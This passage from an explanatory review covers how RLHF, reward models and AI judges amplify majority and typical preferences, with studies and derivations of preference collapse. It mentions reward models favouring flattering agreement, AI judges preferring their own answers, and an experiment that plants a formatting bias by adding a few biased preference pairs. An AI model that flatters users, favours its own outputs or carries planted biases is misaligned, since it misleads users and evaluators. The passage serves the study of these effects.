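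*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before any tuning, Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. The chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The model's greater closeness to American than to Jordanian opinion also grew, from 0.3 to 4.5 points, but the differences between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly. Other models changed similarly.

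GPT-4 supplied the preference data for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, so the shift in those models cannot be blamed on American raters. Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, but Meta did not release the intermediate version that would show how much of the shift came from those preferences and how much from the earlier training on example answers.

Ryan and colleagues also gave Starling, a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences, 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They filled in the names of 181 countries and compared the scores. For the countries that also appeared in Gallup polls of Americans, Starling's ranking closely matched the polls, with correlations of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. On average, it scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States. So a reward model can reproduce a national majority's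 likes and dislikes even when no human rater has voted on them. In this case, those preferences did not carry over to the language model trained with Starling, whose country rankings stayed close to those of its base model.

### Opinions that never reach the rater

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so if a language model never writes an answer that reflects a minority view, even the fairest method of counting votes cannot represent that view. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in samples chosen to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four answers. Three were written to differ in values, and the fourth was a standard answer from the model Llama 3.3.

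The main comparison used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular, rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. People in every country were spread widely along both dimensions, but the 21 language models that the researchers tested in English gave answers almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side. Those answers matched only 41% of the human preferences.

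When four answers were sampled from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one reflected survival values 30% of the time. Someone who writes about coping with a loss and wants a reply that mentions faith would usually have to choose among four secular ones. The usual answers were mainstream among models but not among the people surveyed, so what most models write can differ a lot from what most people prefer.

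Greater variety made minority preferences easier to learn. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. They then had an AI judge pick the answers that best fitted particular values, and fine-tuned models on those choices. When the judge compared the tuned models with the originals on those values, models tuned on ordinary samples won hardly more often than chance, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models tuned on the more varied answers won about 70 to 90% of the time.

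The team used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Earlier datasets such as HH-RLHF usually had one rater per prompt, which makes it hard to tell real disagreement from a careless choice. The wider range of answers and raters may also help explain why Community Alignment's raters showed almost no overall preference for answers that agreed with the user, though its instructions also differed.

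### Majority views as a default

An assistant often has to give one answer to a person it knows nothing about. The answer most people prefer will then satisfy more users than any other. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as a basic requirement that the learned ranking place one answer above another if a majority prefers it. Ordinary reward learning can fail to meet this requirement, as the example with "both" shows, so complaints that it overrides the majority and complaints that it ignores minorities can each be right.

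Majorities are also useful when a question has a correct answer. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than its members if each is more often right than wrong and they judge independently. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The argument is much weaker if the raters all rely on the same newspaper, and it doesn't apply to matters of taste, where there is no correct answer.

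*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a user may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style, and so get a model that suits them on none of the three. Even people with fairly ordinary tastes can lose out. If opinion splits 60–40 on three unrelated questions, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three. With ten such questions, a model that always follows the majority would fully suit only about 0.6% of people.

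Stray and colleagues propose a different standard for political questions. A model should give the answer that both sides approve of equally, chosen from those where neither side's approval could be raised without lowering the other's. They argue that people who disagree need sources they can all trust. The standard applies to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, but not to factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. By default it gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which some would find unfair, but they note that developers could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size.

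The harm a majority default does depends partly on how easily a user can change it. Someone who dislikes bulleted lists can ask for paragraphs. Adjusting for political views is harder, because users may not want to reveal them, and an assistant that knows them may simply agree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that telling a model the user was liberal or conservative moved its answers towards that side, and had more effect than stating the user's race, gender, age or education. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant is in an even worse position, because the student doesn't know to ask about it when the assistant has learned to leave it out.

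## What reward models and AI judges pick up

Developers usually use raters' choices to train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant, and they often use an AI judge in place of raters. Both the reward model and the judge are language models that were first trained on a large amount of text. They may therefore favour familiar answers because raters did, because of that earlier training, or for both reasons.

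In the earlier example of the two restaurants, if 60 of 100 raters chose the famous one, the reward model learns to score it higher. Even if the raters split evenly, the reward model may still favor the famous one, because it starts from a language model whose training text contained that name thousands of times and the obscure one perhaps twice. The score depends on features learned from that text, some of which may already link well-known names with good answers. Training on the preference data would correct this link only if enough pairs contradicted it, and pairs that compare a famous restaurant with an equally good obscure one are probably rare.

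The source of a reward model's bias matters because more careful rating can't remove bias that came from the language model it was built on. Researchers can isolate that bias by training several reward models on the same human choices but building them on different language models. Any systematic difference in their scores then comes from the language models.

### Common words get higher scores

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers repeated this with "best" and "worst", then tested whether more common English words scored higher.

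| Question | Models that scored common words significantly higher | The same, after adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "the best thing ever" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "the greatest thing ever" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "the worst thing ever" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The adjustment is needed because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. A reward model that gives high scores to "love" and "joy" as answers to "the best thing ever" will seem to favor common words, even if it is scoring only sentiment. Christian and colleagues therefore controlled for sentiment using a list that rates words from negative to positive. For "best", the effect then fell below significance in eight of the ten models. The result for "worst" is harder to attribute to sentiment. Positive words are bad answers to that question, so a model that scored only sentiment should have given common words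 lower scores, yet most of the models gave them higher ones.

These counts are the number of models that passed a significance test, so they don't measure the size of the effect. Some of the drop for "best" may also come from a smaller sample, if the adjusted analysis included only words on the sentiment list. The ten models are not independent tests, because five developers built them all from two families of language model.

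Reward models learn from raters' judgments of whole answers, so a one-word answer is an unusual input, and its score may be a poor guide to how the model treats a paragraph. A common word is also not the same as a famous name. Christian and colleagues did search for longer answers with very high or low scores and found several of the same patterns, but they did not formally test their main hypotheses on longer text.

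They suspect that the preference for common words comes from the underlying language model, which learned to assign them high probabilities. Their data cannot confirm this, since the raters may also have preferred common words, as Zajonc's students did when they chose the more common word in 82% of pairs.

A comparison with human rankings suggests that the reward models did not simply favour whatever is best known. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The reward models' rankings of some 7,500 items matched the visitors' only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors put a random pair in the same order about 65% of the time. People ranked "Computer" about 96th, while the models ranked it around 1,350th on average. "Breathing" ranked about 17th with people and 321st with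 the models. The models tended to favour emotional concepts such as "Unconditional love" over everyday things. Because every item has a Wikipedia article, researchers could test for a preference for fame by checking whether the models overrate, relative to people, the items with the most page views.

### The same choices on different language models

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and training settings so that any differences would come from the base models. The Llama-based reward model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than the Gemma-based one did, while the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. Ten published reward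 models showed the same split.

The language models already differed in this way before any reward training. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to achievement words, and Gemma to relationship words. Christian and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two models gave to about 85,500 shared tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. They ranked the tokens by how much more probable Llama made them than Gemma did, using a measure that gives more weight to likely tokens. "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

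Training on preference data slowly reduced the difference between reward models built on different model families. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its biases.

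These experiments concern values, not word frequency or fame, but they show that the probabilities a language model assigns can influence the scores given by a reward model built on it. Base models tend to give famous names higher probabilities, so a preference for fame could arise in the same way.

However, this design would probably miss a bias toward famous restaurants. It reveals only differences between language models, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen may share this bias because they have presumably all read more about famous restaurants than about obscure ones. More preference data would not reduce the bias either if the raters share it too.

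*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers evidence more relevant to typical wording. Reward models ranked text written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, regardless of the training data. This could be a preference for predictable text, since a language model's own text is easy for it to predict, or it could be a response to the base model's usual formatting and length.

### A slight lean in the data, a firm choice by the model

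Reward models can also learn too much from the choices themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each one, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then had the result rewritten without it, so that both versions had been through the same process and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

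People slightly avoided the five features on average (having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

The researchers then looked for the source in 2,500 answer pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. A reward model could learn from these pairs to treat jargon and lists as signs of a good answer.

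The test makes the preference look larger than it is because it records only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model learns exactly the 54% lean towards jargon found in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it scores an answer with jargon 0.18 higher than an otherwise equal answer without it. In a test that compares such pairs, the answer with jargon wins every time, so the 54% lean becomes a 100% preference even though the score gap is small. The same would happen with a small bonus for famous names. This does not explain why the reward models favoured features that people disliked, but it means that the two correlations don't measure the size of the lean on the same scale.

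Reward models liked lists about as much as the people who judged the same test pairs did. The models chose the list version in 89.5% of those pairs, compared with 65.5% in the preference data. In ordinary data, other differences between answers often outweigh the formatting, which makes a strong preference for lists look weaker.

Some of the training data also came from AI judges, so some of what the reward models learned may never have been a human preference. The study shows how a reward model can turn a weak pattern in its data into a consistent preference, but all five features it tested are matters of style or tone. It did not test famous names or mainstream sources. Its jargon result even goes against a simple preference for common words, since jargon consists largely of uncommon ones.

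### Repairing a reward model with counterexamples

The researchers then tried to remove these preferences with more training. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. For example, a clear answer was now labeled better than a worse answer full of jargon. They mixed these new pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models on the mix.

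The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement.

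*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* attributes these increases to overcorrection, because the original models' preference for lists was no stronger than people's, and their preference for flattery was somewhat weaker. The method makes this likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. Correcting a preference for famous restaurants in this way could produce an assistant that avoids good restaurants because they are famous.

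### Do AI judges overrate predictable text?

Two studies from 2024 found that AI judges respond to predictability more strongly than people do. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human experts on 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. It measured predictability by perplexity under a version of GPT-3. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

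Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it rated 5. When experts rated coherence, the averages were 6.80 for summaries rated 2 and 6.36 for those rated 5. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable articles, while the experts did not. Those lower ratings are hard to justify, because a summary does not determine how unusual its source article is.

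Part of the contrast may come from how GPT-4 and the experts used the scale. GPT-4 gave low marks for factual consistency much more often than the experts. If it also gave top marks for coherence less often, its top-rated summaries were a more select group and would differ more from the rest, even if GPT-4 and the experts preferred the same qualities.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) studied AI judges' tendency to favour their own answers. They used pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena on which people had voted. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as a judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time, even though the prompt did not identify which model wrote either answer.

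AI judges may favour their own answers because they find their own text easy to predict. Wataoka and colleagues tested this on six open models, and four favoured predictable text more strongly than the human voters did. So did the versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that they tested later. Once the researchers accounted for predictability, whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference for four of the original six models. They concluded that the bias comes from favouring familiar text. But they could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the most biased judge in their study, because the probabilities it assigns to text were not available.

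Comparing judges with people on the same pairs is a strength of this design, because people should also have favoured predictable answers if those answers were simply better. However, random variation in human votes could exaggerate the difference. Someone who sometimes votes carelessly will seem less sensitive to any feature, so a judge with the same preferences but more consistent choices would appear to favour predictability more strongly.

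Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found only a weak correlation between perplexity and preference, about −0.3 to −0.4. It also found a leaning towards English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

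AI judges and human readers can disagree sharply about creative writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human-written and 100 AI-written stories without revealing who had written them. Human readers rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge rated them higher on all 11 and gave every AI story a perfect score on six, including originality and creativity.

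The judge's scores fell as the stories became less predictable, even its scores for novelty and surprise. Human ratings followed the same pattern much more weakly, with no correlation stronger than −0.23 on any quality. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers may find unpredictable stories disjointed. The human ratings give some independent support to the idea that people favour predictable text, though the researchers did not hold the quality of the stories fixed.

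### Does training make judges lean further?

These studies all examined judges that had already been trained, so they cannot show when the bias arose. *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, from September 2026, followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through training on example answers and then DPO. Training made the stories the models wrote more predictable, and the researchers wanted to know whether it also made the models prefer predictable stories when judging.

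At each stage, the model compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, for ten writing prompts. The researchers measured the probability that the model would name story A or story B as better, and averaged it over both display orders. They used probabilities instead of written verdicts because base models can't reliably follow instructions. Then they estimated how much the probability of choosing a story rose with its predictability, holding length fixed.

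Training barely changed the result. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The estimates are uncertain because they rest on only ten prompts. The one-sided 95% upper bounds on the growth were 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

Those limits are low but not negligible. The OLMo-2 base model already favored the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled that lean. Zephyr's judges showed no clear lean. For comparison, the more typical answer won about 57% of the matched HelpSteer pairs, seven points above an even split, although those ratings were of everyday answers, not stories.

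This result is compatible with the 2024 findings, because a judge can overrate predictable text due to what it learned as a base model, even if later training doesn't add to this bias. The OLMo-2 result fits that explanation, but the Zephyr result does not. The models in both families are also small by current standards, and the earlier studies used different judges and tasks.

Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, and models write more predictably at later stages. This makes a preference for predictable stories hard to distinguish from a preference for other features of later-stage writing. When the researchers adjusted for stage on a subset of pairs, some of the estimates changed sign. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the expected growth, not that the judges favor or disfavor predictable writing. The study also provides little evidence about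 reward models, because developers train those directly on choices, whereas the models in this study learned to write and then served as judges without further training.

Training changed other habits more. When asked which story was more creative, judges from both families gave more weight to length after training, and most also became more likely to pick a story because of its position. On the same question, the trained judges did not reliably choose a story over a scrambled copy of itself. Zephyr's judge chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time after training on example answers. Every judge passed this check when asked which story was better, so the researchers relied mainly on that question.

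### Typical but wrong

Some apparent bias may be plain misunderstanding. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue this about the "familiar knowledge bias" that *OffsetBias* describes. In their example, a user asks what "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there" means. A judge may choose the answer about breaking the ice, the usual idiom, although the speaker did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues call this an error because the judge has misjudged an answer's quality. They reserve "bias" for cases where something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict.

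Their benchmark applies that rule to 12 kinds of bias, including two that are close to prominence bias. For authority bias, they add citations or references to the worse answer. For bandwagon bias, they tell the judge that a majority, such as 90% of people, believe the worse answer is better. They tested 11 judges that write verdicts and seven that output scores, as reward models do, and found significant biases among both kinds. But the authority and bandwagon tests don't compare a famous source with an obscure one, nor does Li and Aral's experiment with links.

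*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether programs that score how well a picture matches a written request favor familiar content over correctness. One request was for a pond scene with an animal and, in the background, a single small branch. The correct picture showed a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect one showed a cat, a much more typical animal, but got the branch wrong. Other pairs used vehicles, furniture and tableware, or people who did or did not fit common social associations.

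The table shows how often each evaluator ranked the correct picture higher, on 900 pairs that people had also judged.

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore (matches pictures with text) | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore (trained on human preferences) | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward (trained on human preferences) | 52% | 48% | 62% |
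| GPT-5 as a judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A program that could not count branches and had no bias toward typical animals would be right about half the time. CLIPScore and PickScore did much worse, so something about the typical pictures earned them higher scores. Image quality is an unlikely cause, because two standard measures rated the correct and wrong pictures almost equally. GPT-5 was close to chance, which could mean that it often missed the detail, that it was sometimes biased toward typical pictures, or both. Ties also counted as failures, so a judge that often gave both pictures the same score would look worse than it was.

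PickScore and ImageReward were trained on human choices, yet they were much less accurate than the people in this test. This does not prove that they inherited the problem from the models they were built on, because the people who supplied their training data chose pictures they preferred, while the people in this test were asked which picture matched the request. Someone might well prefer a picture of a cat to one of a cockroach and still notice that the cat picture does not match the request.

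Roy and colleagues also trained their own evaluator on 12,000 such pairs. It chose correctly 91 to 98% of the time, more often than the human majority. But in every training pair the correct picture was also the less typical one, so the evaluator could have scored well by learning to prefer unusual pictures without checking the details. Testing it on pairs where the typical picture is correct would show whether it had learned to do this. Pairs in which both pictures are correct would come closer to a quality-matched comparison, because a preference for the cat could not be a mistake about the branch.

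## How training enlarges a small lean

Suppose 55% of raters choose an answer that names a famous restaurant over an equally good answer that names an obscure one. An assistant that copied the raters would recommend the famous restaurant 55% of the time, but preference training with a weak KL penalty can lead the assistant to recommend it in nearly every answer.

### What the tuned model converges to

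For a single prompt, let p_ref(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the tuned model's probability and R(y) the reward. The aim of training is to maximise

sum over all answers of p(y) × [R(y) − β × log(p(y) / p_ref(y))]

while the probabilities p(y) add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. An extra sliver of probability must therefore be worth the same on every answer. Calculus gives its worth as R(y) − β × log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) − β. Setting this equal to a constant and rearranging gives log p(y) = log p_ref(y) + R(y)/β + another constant, and so

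p(y) is proportional to p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation. The result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes the constant:

p(A)/p(B) = p_ref(A)/p_ref(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

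In the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(R(A) − R(B)) is the odds that a rater picks A over B. The tuned model's odds of recommending A over B are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters pick the famous restaurant 55% of the time, their odds are 55/45, or about 1.22. At β = 0.1 the power is ten, which raises 1.22 to about 7.4. If the reference model recommended the two restaurants equally often, the tuned model recommends the famous one 88% of the time.

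The table gives the tuned model's share for the more popular answer when the reference model is evenly split. The β values are illustrative.

| β | Raters split 55–45 | Raters split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The 60–40 column fits the earlier example of people disagreeing about which part of a city has the best food. Nobody in that example was biased, yet at β = 0.1 the assistant would praise the old town 98% of the time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 and calculate that an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1.

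A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The result also depends on how often the reference model already named the famous restaurant. If it did so in 10% of its answers, the same 55–45 lean would raise that share to 45%. If it started at 70%, the share would reach 95%.

### Adding a preference for typical wording

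In the equation that Zhang and colleagues used for typical wording, the reward is usefulness plus α × log p_ref(y). Putting this into the solution adds a factor of exp(α × log p_ref(y)/β), which is p_ref(y) to the power α/β. The tuned model's probability is then proportional to

p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness/β)

Equally useful answers have the same last factor, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reference model gives three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and that α is 0.4. The exponent is then 2 at β = 0.4 and 5 at β = 0.1.

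| Answer | Reference model | Exponent 2 | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| Less typical | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Least typical | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |

If α were zero, the shares would stay at 60, 30 and 10% whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training does not change the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards. A good answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare but doesn't become rarer. The typicality term changes these relative probabilities because it gives the largest bonus to the answers that the reference model already gives most often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a preference for typical text in the data can make a model's answers less varied even when the reward model and the optimisation are perfect.

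### Long answers and short ones

The published α of 0.57 cannot go straight into that formula. At β = 0.1 it would give an exponent of 6.7, which would wipe out nearly all variety. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For an answer of T tokens, the average is the sum divided by T, so the exponent is really

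1 + α/(β × T)

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is about 2.1 for a five-token answer, 1.3 for 20 tokens and 1.03 for 200.

An exponent of 1.03 can have a large effect because it applies to the probabilities of whole answers, which differ enormously. If two answers of 200 tokens have typicality scores that differ by 0.6 per token, about one standard deviation in the matched HelpSteer pairs, their total log-probabilities differ by 120. The small addition to the exponent then adds 3.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by about 31. The length cancels out, so the same figure can be calculated directly from the reward gap, which is 0.57 × 0.6, or 0.34. Dividing that by 0.1 gives 3.4.

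Even a factor of 31 changes little between two exact texts, because the reference model already makes one of them many orders of magnitude more probable than the other, but it matters for groups of answers. Each unusual answer is very improbable, but there are far more unusual ways to phrase an answer than typical ones, so unusual answers can together make up half of what the reference model writes. If the typical half leads by 0.6 per token, training raises its share from 50% to about 97%. Answers that one model writes to the same prompt may well differ by less than the HelpSteer pairs did. With a lead of 0.1 per token, the typical half's share would rise to 64%.

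The correction matters more for famous names. Suppose the reference model is 55 times as likely to write the famous restaurant's name as the obscure one's, and the rest of the answer is equally predictable either way. In a five-token answer, which is little more than the name, the preference for typical text multiplies those odds by another 96. In a 200-token answer, the name affects the average much less, and the odds rise by only 12%. The preference for typical text that Zhang and colleagues measured would therefore do little to promote famous names in long answers. A preference for the names themselves, like the 55–45 lean above, would not weaken with length in this way.

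These figures are approximate for two more reasons. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with large base models, whereas preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already trained on example answers. Also, when answers differ in length, the exponent differs between them, so no single power describes the whole change.

### Preference collapse

When β = 1 and the reference model is evenly split, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split, but reference models are rarely so even. If raters prefer an answer 60–40 and the reference model already favours it 80–20, the tuned model gives that answer 86% of the time at β = 1. If the reference model favours the other answer 80–20, the tuned model gives the raters' favourite only 27% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this distortion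 an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

In the extreme case, preference collapse, the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to cause collapse, because always giving the answer that 51% prefer earns the highest average reward. With a penalty, collapse happens when the reference model gives one answer almost all the probability. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's split within a pair was often close to 0–100, while the reward model's splits were much less extreme.

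Length is one likely reason. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a short text is often far more probable than a long one. This also limits what we can conclude about opinions from the finding, because differently worded answers that praise the suburbs count as separate texts. Each can have a tiny probability even if the model praises the suburbs often.

### A penalty that matches the raters

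Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty β × log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) with log p(y) so that the tuned model would reproduce the reward model's preferences. The earlier derivation then gives a probability proportional to exp(R(y)), so the odds between any two answers equal the raters' odds, and a 60–40 split stays 60–40. They also proved that the only other penalties that do this are versions with added terms that leave the optimum unchanged. The average of −log p(y) is the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread, so this method rewards variety with a fixed weight.

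Removing the reference model also removes a safeguard against gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues applied the matching penalty directly to OPT-1.3B, the model's perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344 and its text no longer read naturally. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real answers may not score them low enough. They therefore used the matching penalty only for text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

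They tested this version on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For pairs of answers, they measured the KL divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of about 29% and 41%. Those two results come from different values of β. Across all the values they tried, the best version of the method reduced the divergence by 13% to 41%, which leaves a considerable mismatch.

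The method also made answers longer and less varied. In the Llama-2-7B comparison, average length rose from 108 to 254, and entropy, the paper's measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may concentrate the model on text above the probability threshold. Matching also aims to reproduce the reward model's preferences, including any bias. If the reward model has learned a 55–45 lean towards famous restaurants, perfect matching stops the lean from growing to 88%, but the assistant still favours them 55–45.

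Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part rewards variety, and the other rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Setting the variety weight to 1 leaves the raters' odds unchanged, apart from the reference model's influence. In their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, the method worked best at a setting between this one and standard training, because quality began to fall when variety was high.

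They suggest that noise in the data may explain the fall. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If a question has one right answer and 40 of 100 raters picked the wrong one, an assistant that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time is better than one that reproduces the raters' errors. Enlarging the majority's lead is harmful when the split reflects taste or when the majority was itself biased, but the same setting of β applies in all these cases.

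Some newer methods drop the reward score and instead look for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that these methods cannot in general match the raters' preferences either, and that the mix they find can collapse to a single answer.

### A small dose of biased data

The calculations so far start from a lean that the reward model has already learned. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead introduced a lean into the preference data and followed it through to the tuned model. They studied bold text and lists, which are easy to count. They built a set of 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4, and removed the examples that contained this formatting. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the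 rejected answer was the same text without it.

They trained a separate reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. A win rate of 50% would mean no preference.

| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
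| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists. As with the jargon tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, these win rates don't measure the size of the score gap, so they can't be used in the formula for the tuned model. The added pairs also gave an unusually consistent signal, because the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, the formatted answer always won, and filtering had removed examples that might have contradicted them. Human raters who lean slightly towards famous names give a much weaker signal, mixed with many other differences between answers. But few pairs in ordinary preference data are likely to contradict that signal.

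Zhang, Xiong and colleagues next used the reward models to train assistants. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The researchers then trained the assistant on those pairs using DPO with β = 0.1. The assistant already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more of both after training. The increase was largest for whichever format the reward model had learned to favour. Even the reward model with no added pairs caused an increase, although it had shown almost no preference for lists in the test. Answers with lists may have had other qualities that it scored highly.

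Another experiment began with a version of the model that used less formatting. Instead of collecting all the answers at the start, the researchers had the model write new ones during training and the reward model score them. After 20,000 prompts, this repeated form of DPO had produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, and it ended with clearly more. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores new answers throughout training, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO.

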